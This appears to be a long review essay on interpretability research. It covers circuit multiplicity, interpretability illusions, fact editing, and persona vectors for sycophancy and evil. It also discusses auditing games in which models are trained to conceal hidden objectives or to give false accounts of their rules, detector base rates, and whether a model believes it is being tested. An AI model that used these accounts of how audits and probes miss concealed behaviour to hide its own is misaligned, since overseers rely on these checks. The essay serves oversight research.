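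Some of their evidence is weaker than the rest. When they swapped activations between rare-word and common-word sequences, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. But the swaps worked best in late layers, where the model may already have found the word to copy, so two different ways of finding it could both pass this test. The circuits were also not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits from more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the others.

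They also found that coarse tests can hide the variety of circuits. When testing a circuit, many studies keep all the outgoing connections of each component, even those the search rejected. Testing the shared core this way raised its accuracy by 22 to 85 points. A circuit made of whole attention heads can therefore look like the only one because the test includes so many unselected connections.

### Seven defensible choices

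The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of how they work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asks whether two competent analysts, using the same software on the same model, would describe that logic in compatible ways. The study has a single author and covers one model, GPT-2 small, and one task, indirect object identification.

Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including how to score connections, what to replace a removed activation with and how to measure a circuit's success. Every option came from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and the layers it mostly occupies.

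The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, 41.1% of the total, placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common, 28.5%, placed it in late layers. Among pairs that used the same measure of success, the most influential of the seven choices, 59.4% still disagreed. When Mahale dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers.

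Mahale also disputes the idea that such circuits are interchangeable. If they were, we might expect them to get the same examples right. Mahale measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of examples that two circuits both get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share we would expect by chance given their accuracies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but kappa was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are functionally uncorrelated.

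### Why the two studies disagree

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the same search method and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method itself and, unsurprisingly, found more varied circuits.

The circuits also differed in quality. In the four larger Pythia models, each circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on the words used to find it. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits of the least accurate sizes chose the right name about 51% of the time, roughly as often as a coin flip would. Circuits that inaccurate are weak evidence of whether the model has one mechanism or several.

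Size also affects the overlap between circuits. Half of Mahale's pairs shared 4% of their connections or less. But a circuit with ten connections can share at most 0.1% with one that has 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Nearly a fifth of the pairs combined these two sizes, and Mahale warns that size differences distorted several of the study's overall figures.

Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for accurate circuits, which is harder to dismiss. But for these circuits, kappa mostly measures whether they make the same mistakes. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time would still agree on 90.5% of examples if their mistakes were unrelated. The mistakes may come from whatever the search happened to leave out, in which case the circuits could still be incomplete versions of one mechanism.

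The same doubt applies to Bayat Makou and colleagues, who report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78–93% of examples. Their circuits were right about 88–96% of the time, and if their mistakes were unrelated, that accuracy alone would produce agreement of roughly 79–92%. Kappa might therefore be close to zero for their circuits as well. If so, the two studies differ less in their data than in their criterion for when circuits do the same thing. Mahale checks whether circuits succeed and fail on the same examples, while Bayat Makou and colleagues test whether connections found under one condition also help under another.

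Transfer is the better test of whether there is one mechanism, and the experiment with two rules showed that it can detect a real difference. So Bayat Makou and colleagues make the stronger case about copying in Pythia. Mahale's most convincing result is the practical one that two careful analysts of GPT-2 small could easily give different explanations.

### Separate groups of neurons

A smaller study shows why a network with several sufficient sets of parts doesn't necessarily have several mechanisms. The interpretability company Goodfire gave a language model a riddle about *The Lion King*. The model answered "Scar", but after Goodfire removed 18 neurons it answered "Simba", the main character. Yavuz (2026) asked in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* how many neurons must be removed to cause such a change, and whether removing different neurons would have the same effect.

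Yavuz wrote similar questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", and tested each of three smaller models on up to 11 of them. For every question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This usually made the model prefer the simpler question's answer, in this case "Simba", while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In some cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This happened in 3 of 10 such cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third.

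This happened mostly when the right answer had only a small lead over the wrong one. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 such cases, but in 4 of 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger leads after seeing some of the data, and all the samples are small.

Simple addition could produce this pattern. Suppose each of 12 neurons reduces the right answer's lead by one point. If the lead is just under four points, any four neurons can overturn it, so the 12 split into three separate groups that each suffice. If the lead is just under seven points, it takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven out of 12 must share at least two. The neurons work in the same way in both cases. Yavuz found that the effects were roughly additive, which makes this explanation plausible.

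Yavuz's other experiment used questions about capital cities. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero barely changed it. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their activations from other capital questions also barely changed the lead. The neurons mattered, but apparently not because they carried information about a particular city. The explanation that they carried such information would still have passed the usual comparison with random neurons.

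### When are two interpretations equivalent?

If several explanations of a network pass the tests, it would help to know which of them are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. For example, XOR can be described as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the inputs are neither both 0 nor both 1". If we treat "at least one" and "not both 0" as the same intermediate step, any network that implements one description also implements the other.

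Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva use an approximation that doesn't require knowing the interpretations. They make variants of two models by altering components outside each model's circuit, which should leave its mechanism unchanged. They then measure how closely a linear map can convert one model's activations into another's. The score is 0 if each model is always closer to its own variants than to the other model, and 1 if it is closer to them only half the time, because the activations then provide no evidence that the interpretations differ.

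They tested the method on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four algorithms that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. Models with the same algorithm scored high against each other. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 against each other but only 0.01 against the counting ones, so the score also seems to reflect how closely two algorithms are related.

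On indirect object identification, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 across the two. Other researchers had already found that the two families use different circuits for this task. But models from different families also differ in training data and design, which could make their activations less alike whatever algorithms they use.

The method only partly avoids the problem of multiple circuits. For language models, researchers need a circuit before they can say which components are safe to alter, and a component outside one valid circuit may be inside another. Sun and Toneva also define interpretations relative to a chosen level of detail, because they found that a definition without one fails.

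### Does it matter if there are several?

One reply is that an explanation only has to help us predict and control a network, so it doesn't matter if other explanations work equally well. Méloux and colleagues regard this as a reasonable position, provided researchers state their goals. It works well if the explanations make the same predictions about everything we plan to do. A team can use any of several circuits to predict which word Pythia will copy, but to stop a model from doing something, it has to know every route by which the model can do it. Rival explanations can also make the same predictions for every input tested so far and different ones for new inputs.

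Another reply is that the explanations may describe the same mechanism in different ways. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions but seem to describe the world as built from different quantities. Many physicists treat them as two formulations of one theory because each can be translated into the other. McCracken and colleagues make a similar case for the clock and the pizza. But this reply is only a guess unless someone shows how to translate one explanation into the other.

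A third reply is that stricter criteria would leave only one explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity, the obvious criterion, did not single one out, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for using one more neuron than a completely different one. They are more hopeful about requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, and about combining several kinds of test. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This removes some connections that the search picked by chance, but it would also discard a real alternative that the search rarely selects.

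Researchers can also make weaker claims that don't require a unique explanation. For example, He and colleagues certify that some set of at most $k$ attention heads suffices, which can be true even if there are many such sets.

### Telling a difference of description from a real conflict

The most useful question to ask about two explanations is whether they predict different results for any experiment. Méloux and colleagues' list of interpretations for one XOR circuit contains a good example. In two of them, a neuron we can call P is on when the inputs are the same, and a neuron Q is on when they differ:

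| Inputs | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output neuron can be interpreted either as reversing P and ignoring Q or as copying Q and ignoring P. Both interpretations fit every row, because P and Q are always opposites.

But we can run the network on 0, 1 and give P the activation it has on 0, 0. Now P and Q are both on. The first interpretation predicts an output of 0 and the second predicts 1, so the conflict between them is real and the experiment could settle it. The experiment could also show that both are wrong, if the output falls between 0 and 1 because the network uses both neurons.

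One neuron has three levels of activity, and we can count it as on above 0.78 or above 0.99. Each cut-off merges two of the levels. Both readings follow from the three levels, so they need not conflict. They conflict only if someone also claims that the network uses just one of the two distinctions, and we can test that claim by moving the neuron from one level to another.

Two different circuits can each be enough to do the same task. That the model relies on a particular circuit is a stronger claim, which we can test by removing the circuit and leaving everything else in place. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of their 75 circuits and to less than half a percent for the rest. The remaining connections, including any that only the other circuits used, could not do the task without the ones removed. So these circuits do not look like independent mechanisms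 that could take over from one another.

Mahale treats its two most common statements, about early and late layers, as contradictory, but both could be true of the circuits they describe. Of the statements naming early layers, 86% came from circuits in the largest size class, while 65% of those naming late layers came from the smallest. A large circuit can lie mostly in early layers and still contain the few late connections that make up a small one. This explanation doesn't apply to circuits of the same size, and some of the 27.1% of pairs that still disagree may be real conflicts. Testing this would require experiments on the connections that the two circuits don't share.

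## How well do findings about features and circuits predict behaviour?

Researchers can use an explanation of a network, even one that isn't unique, to predict what the network will do. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a language model's activations that is strongly active when the model flatters people. She calls it the sycophancy direction and predicts that the model will flatter users whenever the direction is active.

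Her prediction combines three claims: that the direction encodes sycophancy and not something related, such as politeness; that activity along the direction helps to produce the flattery; and that this will still be true on inputs nobody has tested. If she is 90% sure of the first claim, 90% sure of the second given the first, and 90% sure of the third given both, she should be only about 73% sure of all three.

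A direction in a model's activations can predict flattery without causing it, just as a barometer predicts storms, so a researcher who only wants a forecast doesn't need the causal claim. But a correlation may break down on unfamiliar inputs, and it gives her no reason to think that suppressing the direction would stop the flattery.

### Labels

Many labels come from probes trained on a network's activations. Barez and colleagues recount that work on probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced an extensive catalogue of the information present in networks. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers inserted into hidden layers. A successful probe is evidence for a label, but the network may not use the information the probe detects, so the probe doesn't establish that the information has a causal role.

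Researchers also label neurons by the inputs that activate them most. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) recall that this can give conflicting results on different datasets. They also cite a 2018 study which found that a popular method for highlighting the pixels that matter to an image classifier was insensitive to whether the classifier had been trained. Sutter and colleagues found a similar weakness in powerful alignment maps, which scored perfectly on untrained Pythia models. Untrained networks are therefore useful controls, because results that are equally convincing on random weights are not evidence of what a network has learned.

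A label can also be roughly right but too broad. *Persona vectors* are directions found by comparing a model's activations when it shows a trait with its activations when it doesn't. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked the vectors for "evil" and "sycophantic" during a model's training, and used a language model to sort the responses used to compute them into finer types. Sadism became more common early in the development of the evil persona, while indirect sycophancy declined throughout. Emotional validation was rare among the sycophantic responses, so the sycophancy vector might be poor at detecting empty reassurance.

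### The interpretability illusion

To test a causal role, researchers often swap activity along a single direction between two runs and see whether the output changes as expected. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a direction can pass this test without carrying the information in ordinary runs. They illustrated the problem with a tiny network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden values:

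$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The value $h_1$ contains the number, but the output does not depend on $h_1$. The value $h_2$ could affect the output, but it is always zero. Only $h_3$ carries the number to the output.

Now suppose we run the network on 1 and swap in activity from a run on 5, along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The two runs differ by 4 in $h_1$ and have the same $h_2$, and the swap spreads that difference over both, adding 2 to each. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Replacing $h_3$ would have given the same output, so we can't tell from this test alone which direction the network normally uses. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, in which a swap activates a dormant pathway.

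They looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small on Wang and colleagues' name task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in layer 8's MLP that seemed to encode whether the right name came first or second. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from that MLP. Swapping activity along the direction reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by 46.7% on average. But the MLP has 3,072 hidden values and writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so many changes to the hidden values have no effect on the rest of the model. Swapping along only the part of the direction that does affect the rest of the model reduced the lead by just 13.5%. Swapping all of the MLP's activity slightly increased the lead.

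A direction in the residual stream did much better. Swapping along it reduced the correct name's lead by 140.7%, so the model on average preferred the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5% after the ineffective part of the direction was removed. Other experiments also supported this direction's role in the circuit. Makelov and colleagues therefore asked for additional evidence about how the rest of the model uses a direction, rather than rejecting such swaps altogether.

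Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that even $h_3$, the obvious carrier of the number, fails the test. They calculated that removing the part of its direction that cannot affect the output, then replacing 1 with 5 along what remains, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

This calculation depends on the length of the remaining direction. Makelov's team rescaled such directions to length one, which Wu and colleagues claim would make the apparent illusion larger. But if we rescale the direction and repeat the swap, the output is 5, so $h_3$ passes. The combination of $h_1$ and $h_2$ also passes, because this network's output is a single weighted sum, and any direction that can affect that sum reduces to the same one. We therefore cannot use this toy network to tell whether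 the test works.

The two teams also disagreed about the evidence from GPT-2. Swapping along the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues take as a failure to find any relevant structure. They routinely saw much higher figures in their own work, such as about 85% on a reasoning task. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in the preferred name's lead, because several components often contribute to an answer and three changes of nearly half the lead would together reverse it. Both teams could accept that the MLP direction poorly explains how GPT-2 small normally picks a name.

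The argument over what counts as an illusion is partly about which re-descriptions of a network to allow. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if we rotate the toy network's hidden values, the suspicious direction takes over the role of $h_3$. In GPT-2, a similar re-description would have to mix activations from different parts of the model.

The difference affects prediction when conditions change. The combination of $h_1$ and $h_2$ predicts the toy network's output perfectly as long as $h_1$ and $h_3$ are equal. If further training changed $h_1$ alone, activity along the direction would change but the output would not. A mistake about the direction's causal role can therefore go unnoticed on familiar inputs and lead to a mistake about the range of conditions in which the direction predicts the output.

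### Finding a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact in a language model is where the model stores it. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, had learned.

The researchers located facts with causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. They then added random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" at the input, and the probability dropped to 0.1%. They restored the original activations a few layers at a time. If restoring some layers brings "Seattle" back, those layers seem to contain the fact. To edit a fact, they used ROME, which makes a small change to the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

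The edits did not work better where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, the usual layer to edit, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that nearly every edit succeeded. On average, edits achieved 99% of the greatest possible improvement at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. This left little variation for tracing to predict, and the failures at the last layer probably account for much of what the choice of layer explained. But the researchers got similar results with other editing methods. In an editing task they designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, the tracing results did relate to success, but the choice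 of layer was still a far better predictor.

The result does not show that tracing found the wrong layers, because tracing and editing test different things. Restoring a layer's activations tests whether they are enough to bring back the right answer, while an edit only needs a place where new weights can override that answer. Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit like ROME's is approximately equivalent to a swap along one direction, so it too can work through a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact. An intervention that changes a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour normally comes from the same place.

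People can edit facts in a model, but Hase and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to think that locating a particular fact shows where to edit it. Some researchers still draw the older conclusion. Naseem (2026) writes in a recent survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, that locating factual knowledge enables people to edit it directly.

### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

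The strongest evidence on how widely such predictions hold comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tested whether a mechanism found on ordinary inputs could predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, would answer unusual inputs correctly. They measured success over many inputs, rather than one kind of mistake as in Gao and colleagues' predictions about brackets, and compared the method with simpler ones.

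Huang and colleagues used five tasks: picking a name, judging whether a price lies between two limits, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions and following an instruction. For each task, they located an important variable of a proposed algorithm inside the model. They then changed the inputs in ways that should not affect the right answer, such as rephrasing them, translating them or adding distracting text. They chose changes that made the model less accurate.

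Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has properly computed the variable, which in the name task is the position of the right name. The researchers take its value from a new sentence and insert it into runs on sentences the model is known to get right. If those runs then produce the name in the corresponding position, the method predicts that the model will answer the new sentence correctly.

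They compared this with two simpler predictors. One was the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives its own answer, which requires no knowledge of its internals. The other was a probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones, using activations at the last token of the input. They scored each method by how often it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. These are some of the results on changed inputs, using the better version of each method where there were several:

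| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names, different language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts, different worked examples | 90%, 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
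| Instruction, rephrased | 97%, 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten changed tasks. Its advantage was smaller on unchanged inputs. Confidence did slightly better on exam questions, and the simple probe did better on prices. The researchers suggest that counterfactual simulation struggles with exam questions because they cover many subjects and share little beyond their multiple-choice format, so the proposed algorithm leaves out most of how the model answers them.

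Access to a model's internals did not guarantee better predictions. On ordinary name sentences, the probe scored 0.82 and confidence scored 0.94. When the researchers rephrased the sentences, the probe fell to 0.44, which is worse than guessing, and confidence fell to 0.65. The probe had learned to recognise something that accompanied right answers in its training data but no longer did after rephrasing. We would expect this kind of failure when someone uses a correlation to infer which inputs a finding will hold for, without establishing a causal role.

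A variable can have the right label and the right causal role and still predict little about behaviour. In some early layers, Huang and colleagues found representations that strongly affected the output when swapped but poorly predicted whether the model would answer correctly on changed inputs. They think the model computes these representations easily even when it goes on to answer wrongly, so the mistakes happen later in the model.

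The method predicts whether an answer will be right, but not what a wrong answer will be. It needs a task with a known algorithm, a supply of verified examples, and many runs of the model for each prediction. Compact proofs can guarantee accuracy over every input, but only for much smaller models.

### Predicting the effects of training

Predicting how further training will change a model is harder. In 2025, researchers found that training a model on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in many other situations, which they called emergent misalignment. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an attempt to predict such changes from directions in the model's activations.

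The researchers worked with Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and focused on three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. For each trait, a program wrote prompts that encouraged or discouraged it and took the difference between the resulting activations as the persona vector. To test whether the vectors had a causal role, the researchers added them to a model's activations. The evil vector made the model write about unethical acts, and the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user.

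The researchers varied the instructions given to the models and found that a vector tended to be active just before a response that showed the corresponding trait. They also measured how strongly sets of training examples activated each vector before training. Anthropic reports that these measurements predicted well which sets would produce which traits. One set contained only wrong answers to mathematics problems, yet a model trained on it showed all three traits.

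The researchers then applied the method to a large collection of real conversations. They trained models on the examples with the highest scores for a trait, on those with the lowest and on a random selection. Compared with random examples, high-scoring ones strengthened the trait and low-scoring ones usually weakened it. This remained true after another language model had removed every example that openly showed the trait, so the vectors identified influential examples that the other model had missed. For instance, requests for romantic roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions made models more likely to make things up.

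*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes such directions as the mechanistic basis of emergent misalignment and argues that training pushes a model along an existing "evil" direction because this is the most efficient way to fit the data. The steering experiments alone don't establish this, because adding a direction can produce a trait even if training normally produces that trait in another way.

A different experiment by Anthropic is better evidence. The researchers added the direction for the unwanted trait to the activations during training and removed it afterwards. The models acquired less of the trait, with little or no loss of general ability. This makes sense if training would otherwise have moved the models along that direction, since adding it meant the weights had to change less.

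These predictions are still about averages. A developer can learn from them that a set of examples will probably make a model more sycophantic, but not which users it will flatter or what kind of flattery it will use. Because a persona vector can cover different versions of a trait, two models with equally active sycophancy vectors might behave rather differently.

### Do auditors do better when they can look inside?

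Auditors often don't know in advance which behaviour to look for. To learn which tools help them, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask someone else to find it. In a well-known example from 2025, Marks and colleagues used a model with a hidden objective. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains that in later auditing games, researchers usually compare an auditor who has a tool with one who doesn't.

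In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), interpretability tools helped a smaller language model, the auditor, uncover a secret that had been trained into another model, which would not reveal it. The auditor did significantly better when it also saw information from these tools than when it saw only a prompt and the reply. The same kind of information from the original model, before the secret was trained into it, did not help, so the tools were not simply giving the auditor more text to guess from.

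A larger comparison was less favourable. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret political loyalties, and trained the models not to disclose them. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then talked to each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

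The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits using only ordinary conversation. The best tools were black-box methods in which another language model wrote many varied prompts and collected the replies. Three of these raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Internal tools helped with some models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference for models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations into features, helped little on any type of model. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

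The tools compared differed in their prompts as well as in whether they looked inside the model. Several of the internal tools, including the sparse autoencoders, examined activations on 50 generic prompts, while the best black-box tools could try prompts chosen to test the investigator's suspicions. If a model's secret loyalty affects it only when a conversation turns to a certain country, activations on generic prompts might contain no sign of it. Targeted prompts might therefore help internal tools too.

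Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which produced useful evidence on their own often didn't help the investigator. Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tools, sometimes it couldn't separate the useful evidence from noise, and sometimes it had the evidence but failed to turn it into a correct guess. So a feature can have the right label and causal role and still not help anyone who doesn't know which of thousands of features to look at.

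In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these problems. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input described a case with ten pieces of information, such as the colour and horsepower of a car, and the rule used one to four of them. An auditor saw the model's decisions on ten cases and had to predict its decisions on others. Some models gave true explanations of their rules, some gave none and some confidently described a different rule.

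When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any tool for examining its internals. When they were missing or false, methods that measure how sensitive the decision is to each piece of information improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

An internal tool can help only if it reveals something that the auditor cannot already work out. Zhong and colleagues make this precise with a limit on the improvement in accuracy:

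$$\text{gain} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I}$$

Here $I$ is the information the tool's output adds about the model's decision on a new case, beyond the example decisions and any explanation. If $I$ is 0.02 nats, even an ideal auditor can gain no more than 10 percentage points. This limit applies to the tool's output, not to the full weights, which always determine the decision.

Their analysis also suggests that some tools failed because the tools' output depended mostly on which pieces of information the input contained and what their values were. Such a tool might correctly show that a model represents the colour of a car without showing whether the colour affects the model's decision, which is what the auditor needed to know.

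Internal tools also help more with some behaviours than others. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical use and asked an auditing agent to find them. All three internal tools helped with biases about race, but steering reduced the recovery score for age by 0.21. The success of black-box audits correlated at 0.79 with how often the models put their bias into words.

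These experiments are useful because researchers know the right answer. But the researchers implanted the behaviours through narrow training, which might leave clearer or stranger traces than ordinary training does. *Would this change your answer?* notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours will help as much with ones that arise naturally.

### When the behaviour is rare

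Even a detector that works well in tests can be wrong most of the time in use. Suppose a probe detects 95% of the responses in which a model does something harmful and gives a false alarm on 1% of the others. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, then 100,000 responses will include about 100 harmful ones. The probe will catch 95 of them, but it will also raise 999 false alarms on the other 99,900. The probability that an alarm is correct is

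$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 8.7\%$$

If half of all responses were harmful, about 99% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. Huang and colleagues tested their methods on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it does not show how many alarms would be correct in ordinary use.

The probe could still be useful, because people would have to check only 1,094 responses to find 95 of the 100 harmful ones. But a single alarm would not justify shutting down a model or accusing it of anything. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1%.

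Adding a second detector, and flagging only the responses that both detect, would also make a flagged response more likely to be harmful. If the second detector were as good as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, about 90% of the responses flagged by both would be harmful, though the pair would miss about ten of the 100 harmful responses. Two probes on the same activations would probably share many of their mistakes, so it might be better to pair a probe with a check on the text of the response.

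## Can evidence from inside a model show that it deceives or knows it is being tested?

People can often recognise a harmful response without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. Deception is harder to recognise, because the same false sentence can be a lie, a mistake, a joke or a line in a play, depending on what the speaker believes and intends. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude towards a proposition, as when someone believes or hopes that it is raining.

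"Knows" implies an attitude too. A model knows it is being tested only if it is being tested and believes so on good grounds. If it mistakes a real user's question for a test, it has a false belief. Developers normally know which conversations are tests, so the difficulty is establishing what the model believes.

Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that is active whenever the model is being tested. To conclude that the model believes it is being tested, they need a bridge principle that links activity in a network to belief. Philosophers disagree about what such a principle should require, because they disagree about what beliefs are.

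### What deception requires

On the standard definition that Williams and colleagues discuss, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to form a false belief. Lying means asserting something you don't believe. A footballer who feints deceives an opponent without lying, and someone who passes on the wrong train time by mistake misleads people without deceiving them.

We can study whether a model causes false beliefs by asking users what they believe after reading its answers. This doesn't show whether the model intends to cause those beliefs, and philosophers dispute whether current models have intentions or beliefs, or can even make assertions. We can avoid this dispute with a weaker definition, under which a model deceives if it persistently gives misleading answers that users predictably misinterpret. Williams and colleagues object that anyone hoping to detect deception from a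 model's internals needs a richer definition, which includes internal states as well as effects on users. But internals could still be useful under the weaker definition, since they might help predict which answers will mislead people.

Researchers have often applied words like "know" and "believe" to models before settling what those words require. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and called their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes generalised poorly. They also argued that a state carrying information about truth is not a belief unless the system uses it to guide suitable behaviour. A tree, for example, has no belief about its age even though its rings carry information about it. According to Williams and colleagues,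 this criticism led Marks and Tegmark to build new datasets and to test whether intervening on the directions they found in a model's activations changed its outputs.

### Attitudes as patterns in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that having a belief does not require any particular internal state. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. We take the physical stance when we calculate from its physical make-up, the design stance when we assume that it works as designed, and the intentional stance when we suppose that it has beliefs and desires and ask what it would be rational for it to do. The intentional stance is usually the only practical choice when playing against a chess computer, so we assume that the computer wants to win and look for its best move. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really does have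 beliefs.

He illustrated the point with a chess programmer's remark that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program stated that rule. The tendency came from many parts working together.

On this view, a model believes it is being tested if supposing that it does is the best way to predict its behaviour in many varied situations. It can have the belief even if nobody ever finds a corresponding direction, and activity in direction 4,112 does not give it the belief if its behaviour lacks this pattern. Internal evidence can still support a claim about belief, because the pattern includes what the model would do in situations nobody has tried. Huang and colleagues showed that knowing a mechanism can help predict whether a model will succeed on unfamiliar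 inputs.

Evidence from inside a model may be useful even on Dennett's view. Two models can be normatively indistinguishable, meaning that they pass the same tests but act differently elsewhere. For Dennett, such models need not have the same beliefs. But testers can't see the difference from the test results, so they need other evidence.

Block's lookup machine is a standard objection to views like this one. It would behave as though it had beliefs, but most people find it hard to accept that it has any. The objection is relevant to what belief is, but somewhat less relevant to what we should infer about a real model.

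### Attitudes as internal states

Jerry Fodor and other representationalists held that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the role of a belief. To show that a model believes something, a researcher therefore has to show both that a feature represents it and that the feature plays that role in the model.

Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that most theories of content rely on information, use or both. According to information theories, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those in training. According to use theories, a state represents what the processing and behaviour it causes are directed at. Recording which inputs activate a direction in the model's activation space gives evidence about the information it carries, and intervening on that direction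 gives evidence about how the model uses it.

Information helps settle what a state represents in perception, but is less helpful for abstract matters such as democracy, and the state's use often leaves several possible contents open. Being tested is fairly abstract, and test conversations tend to share other features, which may include unusual tidiness, invented companies or an easy opportunity to misbehave. A direction that correlates with tests will probably correlate with these features too, so it might represent that the scenario is invented rather than that it is a test. A model could represent a conversation as fictional without representing it as a test, even if every fictional conversation it saw was a test.

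Chalmers adds that on the most popular theories, the content of a system's states also depends on its environment, so a model's weights and activations alone would not determine what its states represent.

The same content can also play different roles. A model might believe that a war has started, want one to start, or suppose, in order to answer a question, that one has started. Chalmers points out that even a complete list of active concepts would not show what the model is representing. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

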